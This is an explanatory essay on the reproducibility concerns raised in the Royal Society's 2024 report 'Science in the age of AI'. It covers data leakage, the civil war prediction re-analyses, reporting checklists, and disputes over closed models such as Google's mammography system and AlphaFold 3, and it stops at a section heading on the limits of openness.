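# Reproducibility and black-box AI models in the Royal Society report "Science in the age of AI"

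## The report and what it means by a reproducible result

The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, published *Science in the age of AI* on 28 May 2024. The report examines how artificial intelligence is changing scientific research. Much of it covers the opportunities AI offers, such as finding patterns in large datasets that researchers would otherwise struggle to see, and three case studies cover its use in climate science, materials science and the diagnosis of rare diseases. The press release, *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), instead leads with the concerns that researchers cannot always explain what their models produce and that a growing number of AI-based studies have results other researchers cannot reproduce.

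### Who wrote it, and on what evidence

Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer at Oxford who has worked on medical images for nearly thirty years, chaired the working group. Its eight other members included Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science at Exeter; Peter Dayan, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics; Alistair Nolan, a policy analyst at the OECD; Paul Beasly of Siemens; and Abigail Sellen of Microsoft Research.

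More than 100 scientists contributed to the report. In *AI in research*, a talk to the UK Research Integrity Office, Areeq Chowdhury (2024), the Society's head of data policy, listed the activities behind it: more than 30 interviews, five roundtables, two workshops on AI safety, two international workshops and three commissioned studies (a taxonomy of AI techniques, a review of patents and a history of disruptive technologies). None of these involved rerunning a study, so the Society relies on other researchers' counts of how often AI-based findings fail.

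One roundtable, held in April 2023 (May in Chowdhury's slides), dealt with reproducibility. The participants included Leonelli; Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton; Joelle Pineau of McGill University, who wrote a reproducibility checklist for machine learning; and Odd Erik Gundersen, whose definitions of reproducibility other researchers in the field have adopted. They know the subject well, but the Society's footnotes on irreproducible AI research include papers by Kapoor and by Pineau, so the roundtable and the footnotes are not independent lines of evidence.

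Peer reviewers read the report, but the Society did not ask them to endorse its conclusions. The working group excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match people across the whole range of mental tasks, so the argument about reproducibility does not depend on forecasts of such systems. It also excluded the provision of high-performance computing, which is a little odd because the report's first recommendation is to give more researchers access to computing power.

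### Training, testing and black boxes

The studies at issue mostly use machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. Suppose a hospital team wants to detect a liver disease from routine blood tests. The team collects the blood results and eventual diagnoses of 1,000 past patients and trains a model on 800 of these cases. For each case, the program predicts a diagnosis, compares it with the true one, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the 800 cases, its predictions closely match the true diagnoses.

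That fit proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorise its examples. So the team holds back the other 200 cases from training as a test set, and uses them only to measure how well the model predicts new cases. The team reports the test score in its paper, and often the whole scientific claim rests on it. The score supports that claim only if the 200 cases were new to the model and resemble the patients about whom the team wants to draw conclusions. Data leakage is a flaw in how researchers collected, split or prepared the data that makes a model look more accurate than it would be on new cases. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of it from 17 fields.

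Some models are easy to understand. Logistic regression, a statistical method, gives each blood measurement a weight, and anyone can see which weights are large. A deep neural network passes the measurements through many layers of arithmetic and may have millions of parameters, few of which mean anything on their own. A model is a black box, or opaque, if it gives useful outputs but researchers do not understand how it reaches them. Interpretability is information about how a model works, such as which measurements the liver model combines and how. Explainability is information about why the model reached a particular conclusion, such as its verdict on one patient.

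In its executive summary, the Royal Society says the "black-box, and potentially proprietary, nature of AI tools" limits reproducibility. These are two separate obstacles, because a company can keep a simple model secret, and nobody may understand a network even when a university has published all its parameters.

### Three meanings of "irreproducible"

The Society defines reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to scrutinise a study's results, replicate them and repeat the experiment. For AI-based work, it also requires the code, the data and the computing environment (the software versions and hardware on which the code ran) to be reproducible. This definition is broad, so a critic who calls a study irreproducible may mean that other researchers cannot scrutinise its results, cannot replicate them or cannot repeat the experiment.

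One problem is that the original code, run again on the same data, crashes or gives different numbers. The cause may be a missing file, a newer version of a software library, or an unrecorded random seed (the number that starts off the random draws in training). Rounding can also change the output, since different hardware does not always give identical results for the same arithmetic. A study that passes this check has computational reproducibility. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report from the Society's American counterparts, uses the word "reproducibility" for this property alone.

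A result may also fail to recur on new data. The National Academies treat this as a question of replicability, meaning whether studies that ask the same question, each with its own data, get consistent answers. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) further divides replication into two types. In a direct replication, an independent team keeps the hypothesis and experimental design but varies the implementation, while in a conceptual replication it tests the same hypothesis with a new experimental design. If a direct replication fails, the original implementation becomes suspect. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret because the new design may be at fault.

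The remaining complaint is that the analysis was wrong, so the conclusion does not follow even though the code runs and the numbers match. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, a finding is reproducible only if its code and data are available and the authors analysed the data correctly.

A result can be computationally reproducible even when the claim based on it is false. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients in the liver study had the disease, and that 10 of those 50 ended up in the test set. The trained model labels every patient healthy, so it classifies 190 of the 200 test cases correctly, and the team reports that it diagnoses the disease with 95 per cent accuracy. The team publishes its code, data, random seed and software versions, and everyone who reruns the study gets the same figure. But the model has found none of the ten sick patients, so the claim that it diagnoses the disease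 is false. Testing it at a second hospital with the same share of sick patients would give 95 per cent again. Accuracy would fall only at a hospital with a larger share, for instance to 80 per cent if one patient in five had the disease. Checking how many sick patients the model identified in the original test set would reveal the failure without a second hospital.

Real studies go wrong in the same way. Four papers in Kapoor and Narayanan's survey report a poor choice of performance measure, such as using accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had shared complete code and data. Four had errors that invalidated their main findings, and these were the only four that claimed complex models did better than older statistical ones. Sharing the code and data had not prevented the errors, but it let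 Kapoor and Narayanan find and correct them.

Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, agree that rerunning is not enough, because the same code on the same data will probably give the same results, which may be wrong. They adopt Gundersen's scheme, which classifies reproductions by how much of a study a second team has recovered: the outcome (the program's output), the analysis of it, or only the interpretation. Gundersen assumes that if the outcome is the same, the same analysis and interpretation follow. In the liver study they might well follow, and both teams would then make the same mistake.

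Machine learning researchers generally use the vocabulary of reproducibility inconsistently. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and presented as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. Their review, *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted the papers into eight different concerns. Fewer than half dealt mainly with whether the same team or another one could get a result again. The largest group, about a fifth, dealt with how to decide which of several models is best.

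The Society's definition covers what a scientist wants from a published result, but it also means that readers can no longer tell from the phrase "irreproducible study" what went wrong. When the Royal Society writes of a growing body of irreproducible AI-based studies, it cites a 2020 article in *Nature* by Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues, who objected to undisclosed code and methods, and a paper by Kapoor and Narayanan that is mainly about faulty analysis. Publishing the code would resolve the objection in *Nature*, but it would only give others a chance to notice a faulty analysis.

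### From opacity to lost trust

The Royal Society argues that because complex models often outperform older methods, scientists and funders may put the use of AI ahead of rigour. It fears that researchers will face pressure to be "good at AI" rather than "good at science". The outputs of complex models are also the hardest to explain. Researchers then document their methods, code and data too thinly, and outsiders often lack the computing power to run the model, so an independent researcher who doubts the result has no good way to check it. In the Society's account, doubtful findings accumulate, somebody eventually acts on one and causes harm, and the public loses confidence in science.

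Some of these links are stronger than others. Missing code stops people from rerunning a study, but opacity alone does not, since people can rerun a model they don't understand. The Society's decision to put opacity at the core of the problem is therefore open to dispute. The Society presents the loss of public trust as a risk. Kapoor and Narayanan voice the same fear without offering data on public attitudes, and Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, still treats society's trust in AI-based evidence as something scientists have to secure.

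### The four recommendations

The Royal Society makes four recommendations, here in outline:

1. Governments, research funders and AI developers should widen access to the computing power and data that AI research needs.
2. Funders and AI developers should make AI tools for science accessible and usable, including for researchers who are not AI specialists.
3. Funders and scientific communities should see to it that AI-based research follows open science, the practice of sharing data, code, methods and results so that others can check and reuse them.
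4. Scientific communities should build the capacity to oversee the AI systems they use and to keep that use ethical.

Only the recommendation on open science addresses reproducibility directly. The Society suggests that funders ask for reproducibility checklists and data-sharing protocols in grant applications. It wants universities and journals to give career credit for failed results, released datasets and registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan. Credit for failed results matters most for findings that do not recur on new data, because a researcher who collects new data and does not see the same result currently gains little by reporting it. For company-led research, the Society asks policy makers to consider mandating the responsible release of benchmarks, training data and methods.

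Wider access to computing matters for reproducibility because a group that cannot afford to run a large model cannot validate it, even if the published code is complete. The recommendation on usability contributes through training, which the Society wants to help every scientist recognise when a team needs a specialist in data or programming, and when a complex and opaque technique could undermine the quality of the results. This advice would have helped the liver team, which needed a statistician far more than a code repository.

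Oversight is the topic least closely connected to reproducibility, and it partly conflicts with openness. The Society says that opaque models and the limited transparency of commercial ones make it harder for scientists to oversee AI. But it also warns that people could misuse open science practices in ways that increase safety and security risks, and it asks funders, institutions and companies to combine openness with safeguards. It leaves the question of how to balance the two to further work.

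## Checking a study for data leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers in 17 fields affected by data leakage by adding up those identified in 22 earlier papers. Many of the 22 were reviews in which researchers had checked work in their own field, so the leakage was found separately in different fields. The Royal Society's report, in its only passage on data leakage, mistakenly says that leakage in one study may affect the 294 papers, as if a single faulty study had spoiled the others.

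Kapoor and Narayanan update their survey on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which by May 2024 listed 41 reviews that had found problems in 648 papers across 30 fields. Twenty of the 41 entries give the number of papers examined, and those reviews found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 per cent. This percentage is not a reliable estimate for all AI-based research, because the papers were not a random sample of it. The rate was 18 out of 122 in one neuroimaging review and 156 out of 171 in a review of legal research, which accounts for almost a quarter of the 648 papers. The other 21 entries omit the number examined, and seven of them concern just one paper.

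The total also depends on who checks the papers and how thoroughly. Most reviewers read the papers without checking the code, so they will have missed errors. The essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the count a vast underestimate and suggests that medical fields dominate it because they put more effort into reviewing past work. The count also depends on judgement. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), the preprint of the survey, counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, while the current list counts 16. The survey is good evidence that leakage is common in many fields, but it cannot show what share of all papers is affected.

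### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight kinds of leakage. The crudest is to have no test set. A reader can usually spot this by checking whether the methods section gives the number of cases kept out of training. Researchers can also use cross-validation instead of one fixed test set. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served once as the test set.

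Information from the test set can leak into training while researchers prepare the data. Suppose the liver team fills in missing blood values with averages over all 1,000 patients before splitting the data. The training data then contain information about the test patients. The leak is worse if the team copies the records of its 50 sick patients several times to balance the two groups before splitting, because copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. A checker should look in the code for anything done before the split. The team should split the data first, work out every adjustment from the training data alone, and apply it unchanged to the test set.

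Statisticians disagree about one exception, which is screening features (the measurements that a model uses) on all the data without using the outcome, for instance by keeping the features that vary most. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, allows this, but *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that it is safe.

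Nobody defends selecting features on all the data when the selection uses the outcome, because it can make a model look accurate even when the features can't predict the outcome. Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* give an example with measurements of 1,000 genes from 200 people, some of whom have cancer. The researchers use all 200 people to pick the 20 genes most strongly related to cancer, then cross-validate a model that uses only those genes. If half the people have cancer and the gene measurements are pure noise, no model can predict cancer better than a coin toss.

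For any one gene, the averages of the two groups will still differ a little by chance, typically by about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary). Among 1,000 genes, the 20 with the largest differences will differ by about 0.38 on average. One such gene is almost useless for diagnosis, but a model can add up all 20, counting each in the direction of its chance difference. The gap between the groups is then 20 × 0.38, or about 7.5, while the standard deviation within each group grows only to √20, or about 4.5. A cut-off halfway between the groups puts about 80 per cent of people on the correct side.

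Cross-validation does not detect the problem because the researchers picked genes that happened to separate all 200 people, including the ones in each test part. If they pick the genes again in each round, using only the 180 people in the training parts, accuracy falls to about 50 per cent. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* quotes the textbook's rule that "cross-validation must be applied to the entire sequence of modeling steps".

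Ambroise and McLachlan found the same effect in real gene data in 2002. According to *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, the datasets had fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 features. Selecting features first gave error rates close to zero, but error was 15 to 20 per cent higher on samples not used in the selection. In one dataset the estimated error could be zero even with scrambled class labels. This suggests that anyone who has a study's code can test for leakage by shuffling the outcomes, rerunning everything from the first step, and checking whether the model still seems to work.

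Duplicates are a simpler problem. If the same record is in both the training and test sets, the model can get it right by remembering it. Duplicates are easy to miss when researchers combine public datasets. A case study in *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on leakage-checking software, found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples across gene-expression studies, even in the workflow designed to prevent leakage. Many were probably repeat measurements, or samples from a patient who appeared in more than one study. Researchers should search for near matches as well as exact ones, then delete the extras or keep each pair in the same set.

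Some features are illegitimate because they reveal the outcome being predicted. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. For each feature, a checker should ask whether its value would be known at the moment of prediction, which often requires knowledge of the subject. A perfect score is also a warning sign. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of engineering students who drop out, the first models scored 1.00 on every test. The researchers distrusted this result, and when they found and removed variables that leaked the outcome, the F1 score fell to about 0.94. F1 combines the share of dropouts a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

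Leakage through time occurs when a model trains on later data than it is tested on. A random split of records from 2000 to 2020 lets a model train on records from 2019 and then be tested on records from 2005. If a paper claims that its model can forecast, every test case should date from after the training data.

Related cases are harder to handle. A hospital may have several tissue slides from each patient, and a random split puts slides from the same patient in both the training and test sets. The model can then learn to recognise patients, although the paper claims that it works on new ones. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the data by patient, or by whatever else links the cases, such as protein family, but often they don't know what the links are. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists some symptoms of leakage, including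 unusually high accuracy and a model that almost never confuses one category with another.

Finally, the test set may not represent the people or places the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A checker should compare the cases excluded from the study with the population named in its conclusion. If they differ, the researchers can test on a more representative sample or narrow the claim. Earlier work did not treat this sampling bias as leakage, and excluding it would make the survey's count somewhat smaller.

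### The civil war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on civil war prediction and found that such errors invalidated the main findings of four papers. They found 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021, of which 15 focused on predicting civil war and used separate training and test data. Twelve of those shared complete code and data. The four invalidated papers were by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019) and Kaufman and colleagues (2019), all in leading political science journals.

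Muchlinski and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and tested it on a separate set of cases. More than 95 per cent of the values in that test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values in it. The researchers filled the gaps with a program that processed the training and test data together and also used the outcome, war or peace. The program therefore tended to give each test case values that matched its outcome.

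Kapoor and Narayanan examined the effect in one variable, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the filled-in values fell into two separate clusters. A random forest can learn that peace goes with a narrow band of values, but logistic regression cannot, because it has only one weight per variable. So the error raised scores in general, but it helped the random forest more than logistic regression.

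Colaresi and Mahmood, and then Wang, reused the filled-in training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had released, so they repeated the error. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake. They tried to predict whether a country was at war in a given year using features that included indicators of the start of a civil war and counts of civil wars in progress, taken from several datasets.

The table gives the best score for each type of model. For the first three studies, the score is the AUC, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the score is accuracy.

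| Study | Source of the leak | Complex model, published | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, published | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Gaps filled using training and test data together | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reuse of filled-in data | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | Reuse of filled-in data | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
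| Kaufman and colleagues | Features that reveal the outcome | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, the complex models have little or no advantage. Wang's lead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.01, and it disappears when the models train on the years before 1988 and predict later ones. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, no model beats the rule that a country will be in the same state as last year, which is right 97.5 per cent of the time. The corrected figures are better for comparing models than for judging how predictable civil war is. Kapoor and Narayanan say that a test set with 95 per cent of its values missing is not desirable.

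Reading the papers would not have exposed any of this, because Muchlinski and colleagues did not report how much of their test data was missing, and the error was in how their code filled the gaps. Critics who knew the study well also missed the error, both in Wang's paper and in another critique in the same journal. Muchlinski and colleagues replied to both critiques with revised code that still contained it.

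### Model info sheets

Since reviewers rarely have time to go through code, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a model info sheet with 21 questions. In their answers, authors argue that the test set had no influence on training, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. They have to say, for example, how they kept the training and test sets separate when filling in missing values, and whether the data contain duplicates. Writing this down may help authors notice mistakes, and it gives reviewers specific statements to challenge.

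Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheets would have detected the leaks in all four civil war papers. This is weak evidence that the sheets work in practice, because they designed the questions and already knew the answers. The original researchers might have sincerely written that their training and test data were separate.

Nobody can verify such an answer without the code, data and computing environment, and a false one may reassure reviewers who would otherwise have been suspicious. If neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning, they will miss subtle leaks. The sheets also do not cover other kinds of error, though broader reporting checklists such as REFORMS cover some of them. For example, one of the 12 civil war papers, by Blair and Sambanis, had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test set. Its reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to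 0.95, so the data were not enough to show that its model was better than its rivals.

### Which leaks to look for first

Some leaks inflate results much more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran 29 experiments on a collection of 2,047 datasets, most of which compared a correct analysis with one that differed only by a single leak. Rescaling the data or removing outliers before the split, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed the AUC by 0.005 at most. Trying several models and keeping the one with the best test score raised it by 0.040 on average, and keeping the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. A checker with limited time could therefore start by asking how many models a team tried and whether it used the test set to choose among them.

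Selecting features on all the data made almost no difference in a typical dataset, which had about 1,900 cases and 18 features. The average gain was 0.018 across 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases. The cancer example is far more extreme, with five features per case. Leakage through time added 0.023 on average in 14 datasets with genuine dates, and random splits concealed it.

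Preparation errors are still not safe to ignore, despite these averages. Filling in missing values inflated the scores in the civil war studies by much more than 0.005, because so many values were missing and the program used the outcome to fill them. Roth also used standard public datasets, so the results show how much a given leak inflates a score but not how often scientists make the mistake.

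Large pretrained models add a problem that a careful split cannot solve. A language model has already been trained on an enormous body of text before a research team uses it. Suppose the liver team asks such a model to diagnose patients from published case reports. Even if the team has never given the model those reports, its earlier training data may have included them, along with the diagnoses. This is called contamination, and it has the same effect as duplicating test cases in the training set, but here the team did not assemble that set and often cannot inspect it.

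In Roth's experiments, copies of test cases in the training data inflated the scores of all six algorithms, generally more for those better able to memorise individual cases. The experiments used tables of data, and Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to text and images. Still, a language model can memorise a great deal, so a checker should compare the publication date of the test material with the date the model's training data end. Unpublished cases are the safest test, provided nobody has already submitted them to a service that may use them for training. If the developer does not disclose the training data, the team cannot honestly answer the info sheet's question about duplicates for anything published before the model was trained.

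## Recording and sharing enough for others to repeat a study

Most of the checks for leakage are impossible without a study's code and data. The table lists the practical barriers that the Royal Society describes and shows what would go wrong if a second hospital tried to repeat the liver study with one item missing.

| Missing item | What happens to the second team |
|---|---|
| Data | It has to find its own patients. If its results differ, it cannot tell whether the patients or the analysis made the difference. |
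| Code | It has to write its own program from the article and guess at whatever the article leaves out. |
| Settings, such as the number of passes through the training data | It has to search for values that work, and may end up with a different model. |
| Software versions and hardware | The program may crash or give slightly different numbers. |
| Trained model | It can train a similar model, but it cannot test the original one on its own patients. |
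| Computing power | It has everything else and still cannot run the program. |

A trained model and the code that trained it are useful for different checks. With only the model, the second hospital could test how well the model diagnoses new patients. The hospital would need the code to check whether the first team had used the test set to choose the model's features.

### Two disputes over closed models

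In 2020 a Google team led by Scott McKinney published a study in *Nature* on a system for detecting breast cancer in mammograms. The team reported that the system outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on populations it had not been trained on. They did not release the trained model or the training code, which they said depended on Google's internal tools and hardware.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in the same journal, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020). Their co-authors included Pineau, as well as Hastie and Tibshirani, whose textbook sets the rule on cross-validation. They found that, of the 16 basic training settings that applied to the system's three neural networks, the original paper left out eight and was unclear about a ninth. For two of the networks, it gave neither the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment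 moves the parameters, nor the number of epochs (passes through the training data). It also left out the settings for augmentation, in which the program randomly alters training images to add variety. According to The Batch's *Pushing for reproducible research*, Haibe-Kains compared this to a cake recipe that lists the ingredients without the amounts.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues thought Google could have released the code even if outsiders could not easily run it, perhaps with a small artificial dataset to show how it worked. If the patient data had to stay private, the team could still have published the model's predictions next to the correct diagnoses so others could redo the statistics. They wrote that without such materials, the paper was closer to "a promotion of a closed technology" than to a scientific publication.

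McKinney and six colleagues replied in the same issue. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to their largest dataset, a British collection called OPTIMAM, and that another group had already published results from it. The other dataset belonged to an American hospital system, so it was not theirs to share.

They conceded nothing about the code. They argued that much of the system used software Google had already made public, and that most of the rest had little scientific value because it moved data around and coordinated Google's computers. This is the weakest part of the reply, because readers have to trust the authors' description of code they cannot see, and leaks often occur in routine code for handling data. In the civil war studies, the fatal error was in a step that filled gaps in a spreadsheet.

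The team had better reasons for keeping the trained model closed. Regulators would probably treat it as a medical device, and someone might use it on patients without approval. The team also wanted to keep medical AI commercially viable. But the danger to patients comes from unrestricted release, and Google could have let a few independent investigators test the model without making it public.

The Batch's *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes two later British studies that tested Google's system on new patients. In one, the system examined 116,000 mammograms from five hospitals and found 54 per cent of the cancers, against 44 per cent for the first of the two doctors who normally read each scan. It was about as good as that doctor at clearing healthy women. In a live trial at 12 clinics, which did not affect anyone's care, it again found more cancers than the first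 doctor. These results are better evidence that the system works than a rerun of the 2020 code would have been. But Google researchers, including Christopher Kelly, who had co-signed the reply in *Nature*, helped to run both studies, and outsiders still could not check the system without the company.

*Nature* faced the same argument again in May 2024, four years after the mammogram study, when it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the program's code. AlphaFold 3, made by Google DeepMind, predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Roland Dunbrack, one of the peer reviewers, had repeatedly asked for the code but never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and nine other scientists wrote to the journal in protest. Their letter had more than 1,000 signatures by 28 May, the day the Royal Society's report came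 out, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

DeepMind had offered the program only through a website, partly to protect commercial interests, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using it to develop drugs. After the protest, it promised a fuller release within six months. *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* news story reposted by Human Progress, explains that DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use in November 2024, but academics had to request the model's parameters. Public pressure led DeepMind to release code it had withheld when a reviewer asked for it, though scientists at drug companies still could not use it.

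### Does sharing code and data help?

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to repeat 30 AI studies, the ten most cited from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They ruled out eight because repeating them would have required collecting new data or using special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the original authors. Seven of the 22 had shared both code and data, and the team reproduced six of these (86 per cent) at least partly. The other 15 had shared only data, and the team reproduced five (33 per cent).

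This is the most direct evidence that sharing code helps, but it is limited. There were so few studies that the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 49 to 97 per cent with code and from about 15 to 58 per cent without it. Researchers who share their code may also be more careful in other ways. The standard for success was also low. A study counted as partly reproduced if a single experiment led to the original conclusion, and as fully reproduced if every experiment the team managed to finish did so. The team did not finish all the experiments in any of the studies with code, and in one of them it finished only one out of ten.

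The failures are more informative than the rates. In five cases the dataset online did not match the one in the article, and in four the authors had not explained how they split their data. None of the studies with either problem could be reproduced. Untidy or incomplete code did much less harm, and the team reproduced all four studies that had left out their random seeds. (The team also ranked the problems with a logistic regression that used 20 types of problem to classify 22 studies. It had no test set, so its 91 per cent accuracy means very little.)

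Gundersen and colleagues cite three projects with lower success rates. Researchers in those projects only ran the published code, and could repeat 25, 26 and 32 per cent of the studies they selected. Gundersen's team also wrote missing parts of the code and counted partial successes, which may explain much of the difference.

AI agents, meaning models that can run programs and act on the results, are taking over some of this work. CORE-Bench, a test published in 2024, uses 90 scientific papers. An agent receives a paper's code and data, and in the hardest version it has to install the right software, work out how to run the code and answer questions about the output. At first, the best agent got 21 per cent of these tasks right. In December 2025 Kapoor, who helped to create the test, declared it solved after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95 per cent, once the graders had corrected errors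 in the marking. However, the papers came from a website that hosts code already known to run, so the test doesn't show how agents cope with the kinds of problems that stopped Gundersen's team, such as missing files or mislabelled data.

A perfect rerun by a person or an agent establishes only computational reproducibility. Gundersen and colleagues warn that the code may contain errors or may not do what the article describes. An agent would be more useful if a reviewer also asked it to compare the code with the methods section or to test for leakage by shuffling the outcomes.

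### Reporting checklists

The Royal Society's remedy for thin documentation is to have researchers record more of what they did, usually with a reporting checklist. Three are prominent:

- **REFORMS** is for machine-learning research in any science. Kapoor, Narayanan and others drew up its 32 questions, which cover the aim of the study, its code and data, leakage, uncertainty and how far the findings generalise.
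- **CLAIM** is for AI in medical imaging. Authors explain, among other things, how they established the correct diagnosis for each image and whether they split the data by image, patient or hospital.
- **TRIPOD+AI** is for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. Its 27 items include the choice of participants, the sample size, fairness between groups of patients, and the availability of the protocol, data and code.

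One item in CLAIM covers the details of training, including augmentation, settings and the number of models trained. The liver team studied blood tests rather than images, but it could fill in the same item like this:

> We trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 epochs, using the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32 patients. We used no augmentation. We trained 12 versions and chose one by cross-validation on the 800 training patients.

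That takes three sentences. Similar entries from McKinney's team would have supplied most of the settings that Haibe-Kains and colleagues could not find. The last sentence also matters because choosing among versions by their test scores was one of the most damaging leaks in Roth's experiments.

A model card is a similar record for a trained model. The developers state what the model is for, what data they trained it on, how well it performs for different groups and where it fails. A hospital could use one to check whether anyone had tested the model on patients like its own.

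The Royal Society wants standards but considers a universal approach to reproducibility undesirable. These positions are compatible as long as the standards are for what researchers disclose. A study that trains a robot in a simulator has no patients to divide between training and test sets, so requiring every paper to describe that split would make no sense, but the researchers can still report which version of the code they used. The drawback of separate checklists is that they overlap. All three could apply to a model that predicts liver failure from scans, and its developers might reasonably wonder which to fill in.

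It is less clear that checklists change what authors do. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both code and open data rose from 11 to 64 per cent. Four of the conferences introduced checklists between 2019 and 2023, and the fifth introduced an optional statement. The researchers compared how fast each of seven kinds of documentation was spreading at each conference before and after the change. Documentation spread faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, no better than chance.

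At NeurIPS, the first of the conferences to adopt a checklist, the share of papers with code rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 points a year after it. Pineau and colleagues had earlier credited the checklist with an increase in shared code, but they may have measured a trend that had already begun. Descriptions of hardware were the exception, rising by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and 11.7 after it. Perhaps a checklist works best for items that are easy to supply and that authors had not thought to include.

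Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64 per cent of the 2024 papers were reproducible, up from 28 per cent of those from 2014. They calculated this without rerunning any of the studies. They multiplied the share of papers with code and data (also 64 per cent) by Gundersen's success rate for such studies (86 per cent), then added the share with open data alone (27 per cent) multiplied by 33 per cent. The estimate therefore depends on 22 replications of much older papers. If the true success rate with code and data were 49 per cent, the bottom of its confidence interval, the figure for 2024 would be about 40 per cent. The language model also counted any link to code without checking that it worked.

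These conferences are for AI specialists, but the Royal Society is at least as worried about biologists and doctors who use AI, and reporting standards in their fields seem to be worse. Noble finds that surprisingly few science journals and conferences insist on rigorous evaluation and reporting. They typically ask only for a model's accuracy and sometimes its explainability, whereas she wants researchers to test for bias and safety as well. She says checklists such as CLAIM and REFORMS have been adopted only relatively recently. She also says that peer reviewers cannot verify models by reproducing them, so they have to trust a paper's description of its methods, helped where possible by comparisons with other models on common data. A completed checklist makes that description fuller, but reviewers still have to trust it.

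### Making it worth researchers' while

The Royal Society suggests that funders ask for checklists in grant applications. Applicants have not yet done the study at that stage, so they can only promise what they will do. Experience at the AI conferences suggests that asking is not enough. A funder that wanted more than promises would have to compare the finished study with the checklist and act on any differences.

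Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results, so readers can check whether they kept to the plan. If the liver team had announced in advance which model it would test and how it would measure success, readers could see whether it had later switched to whichever version scored best. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, recommends preregistration and the reporting of negative results, drawing on the experience of other sciences that have had reproducibility crises. Preregistration is less convincing for studies of public datasets, because nobody can prove that the researchers had not already tried a few models on the data.

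Career credit for released datasets may be the Society's best-targeted proposal. Poorly described data were the clearest cause of failure in Gundersen's replications, and careful description takes time that a researcher could spend on another paper. Credit for failed results would also help, because half of the 22 replications did not succeed and anyone planning to build on those studies would want to know.

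The Society suggests requiring companies to release benchmarks, training data and methods, which would matter most for the models they keep closed. Published industry research may be less of a concern, since Coakley and colleagues found that papers with at least one author from industry have documented their work more thoroughly than purely academic ones since 2018. But the share of papers from industry has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and the researchers suspect that what companies still publish is essentially academic or no longer gives them a competitive edge. Gundersen and colleagues warn that experiments on large language models may be almost impossible to reproduce independently when the developer releases neither code nor training data. Benchmarks would be the easiest part of the mandate to meet. Training data are harder to release because a company may have no right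 to share them. Google, for example, had no right to share the American mammograms.

### When openness has limits

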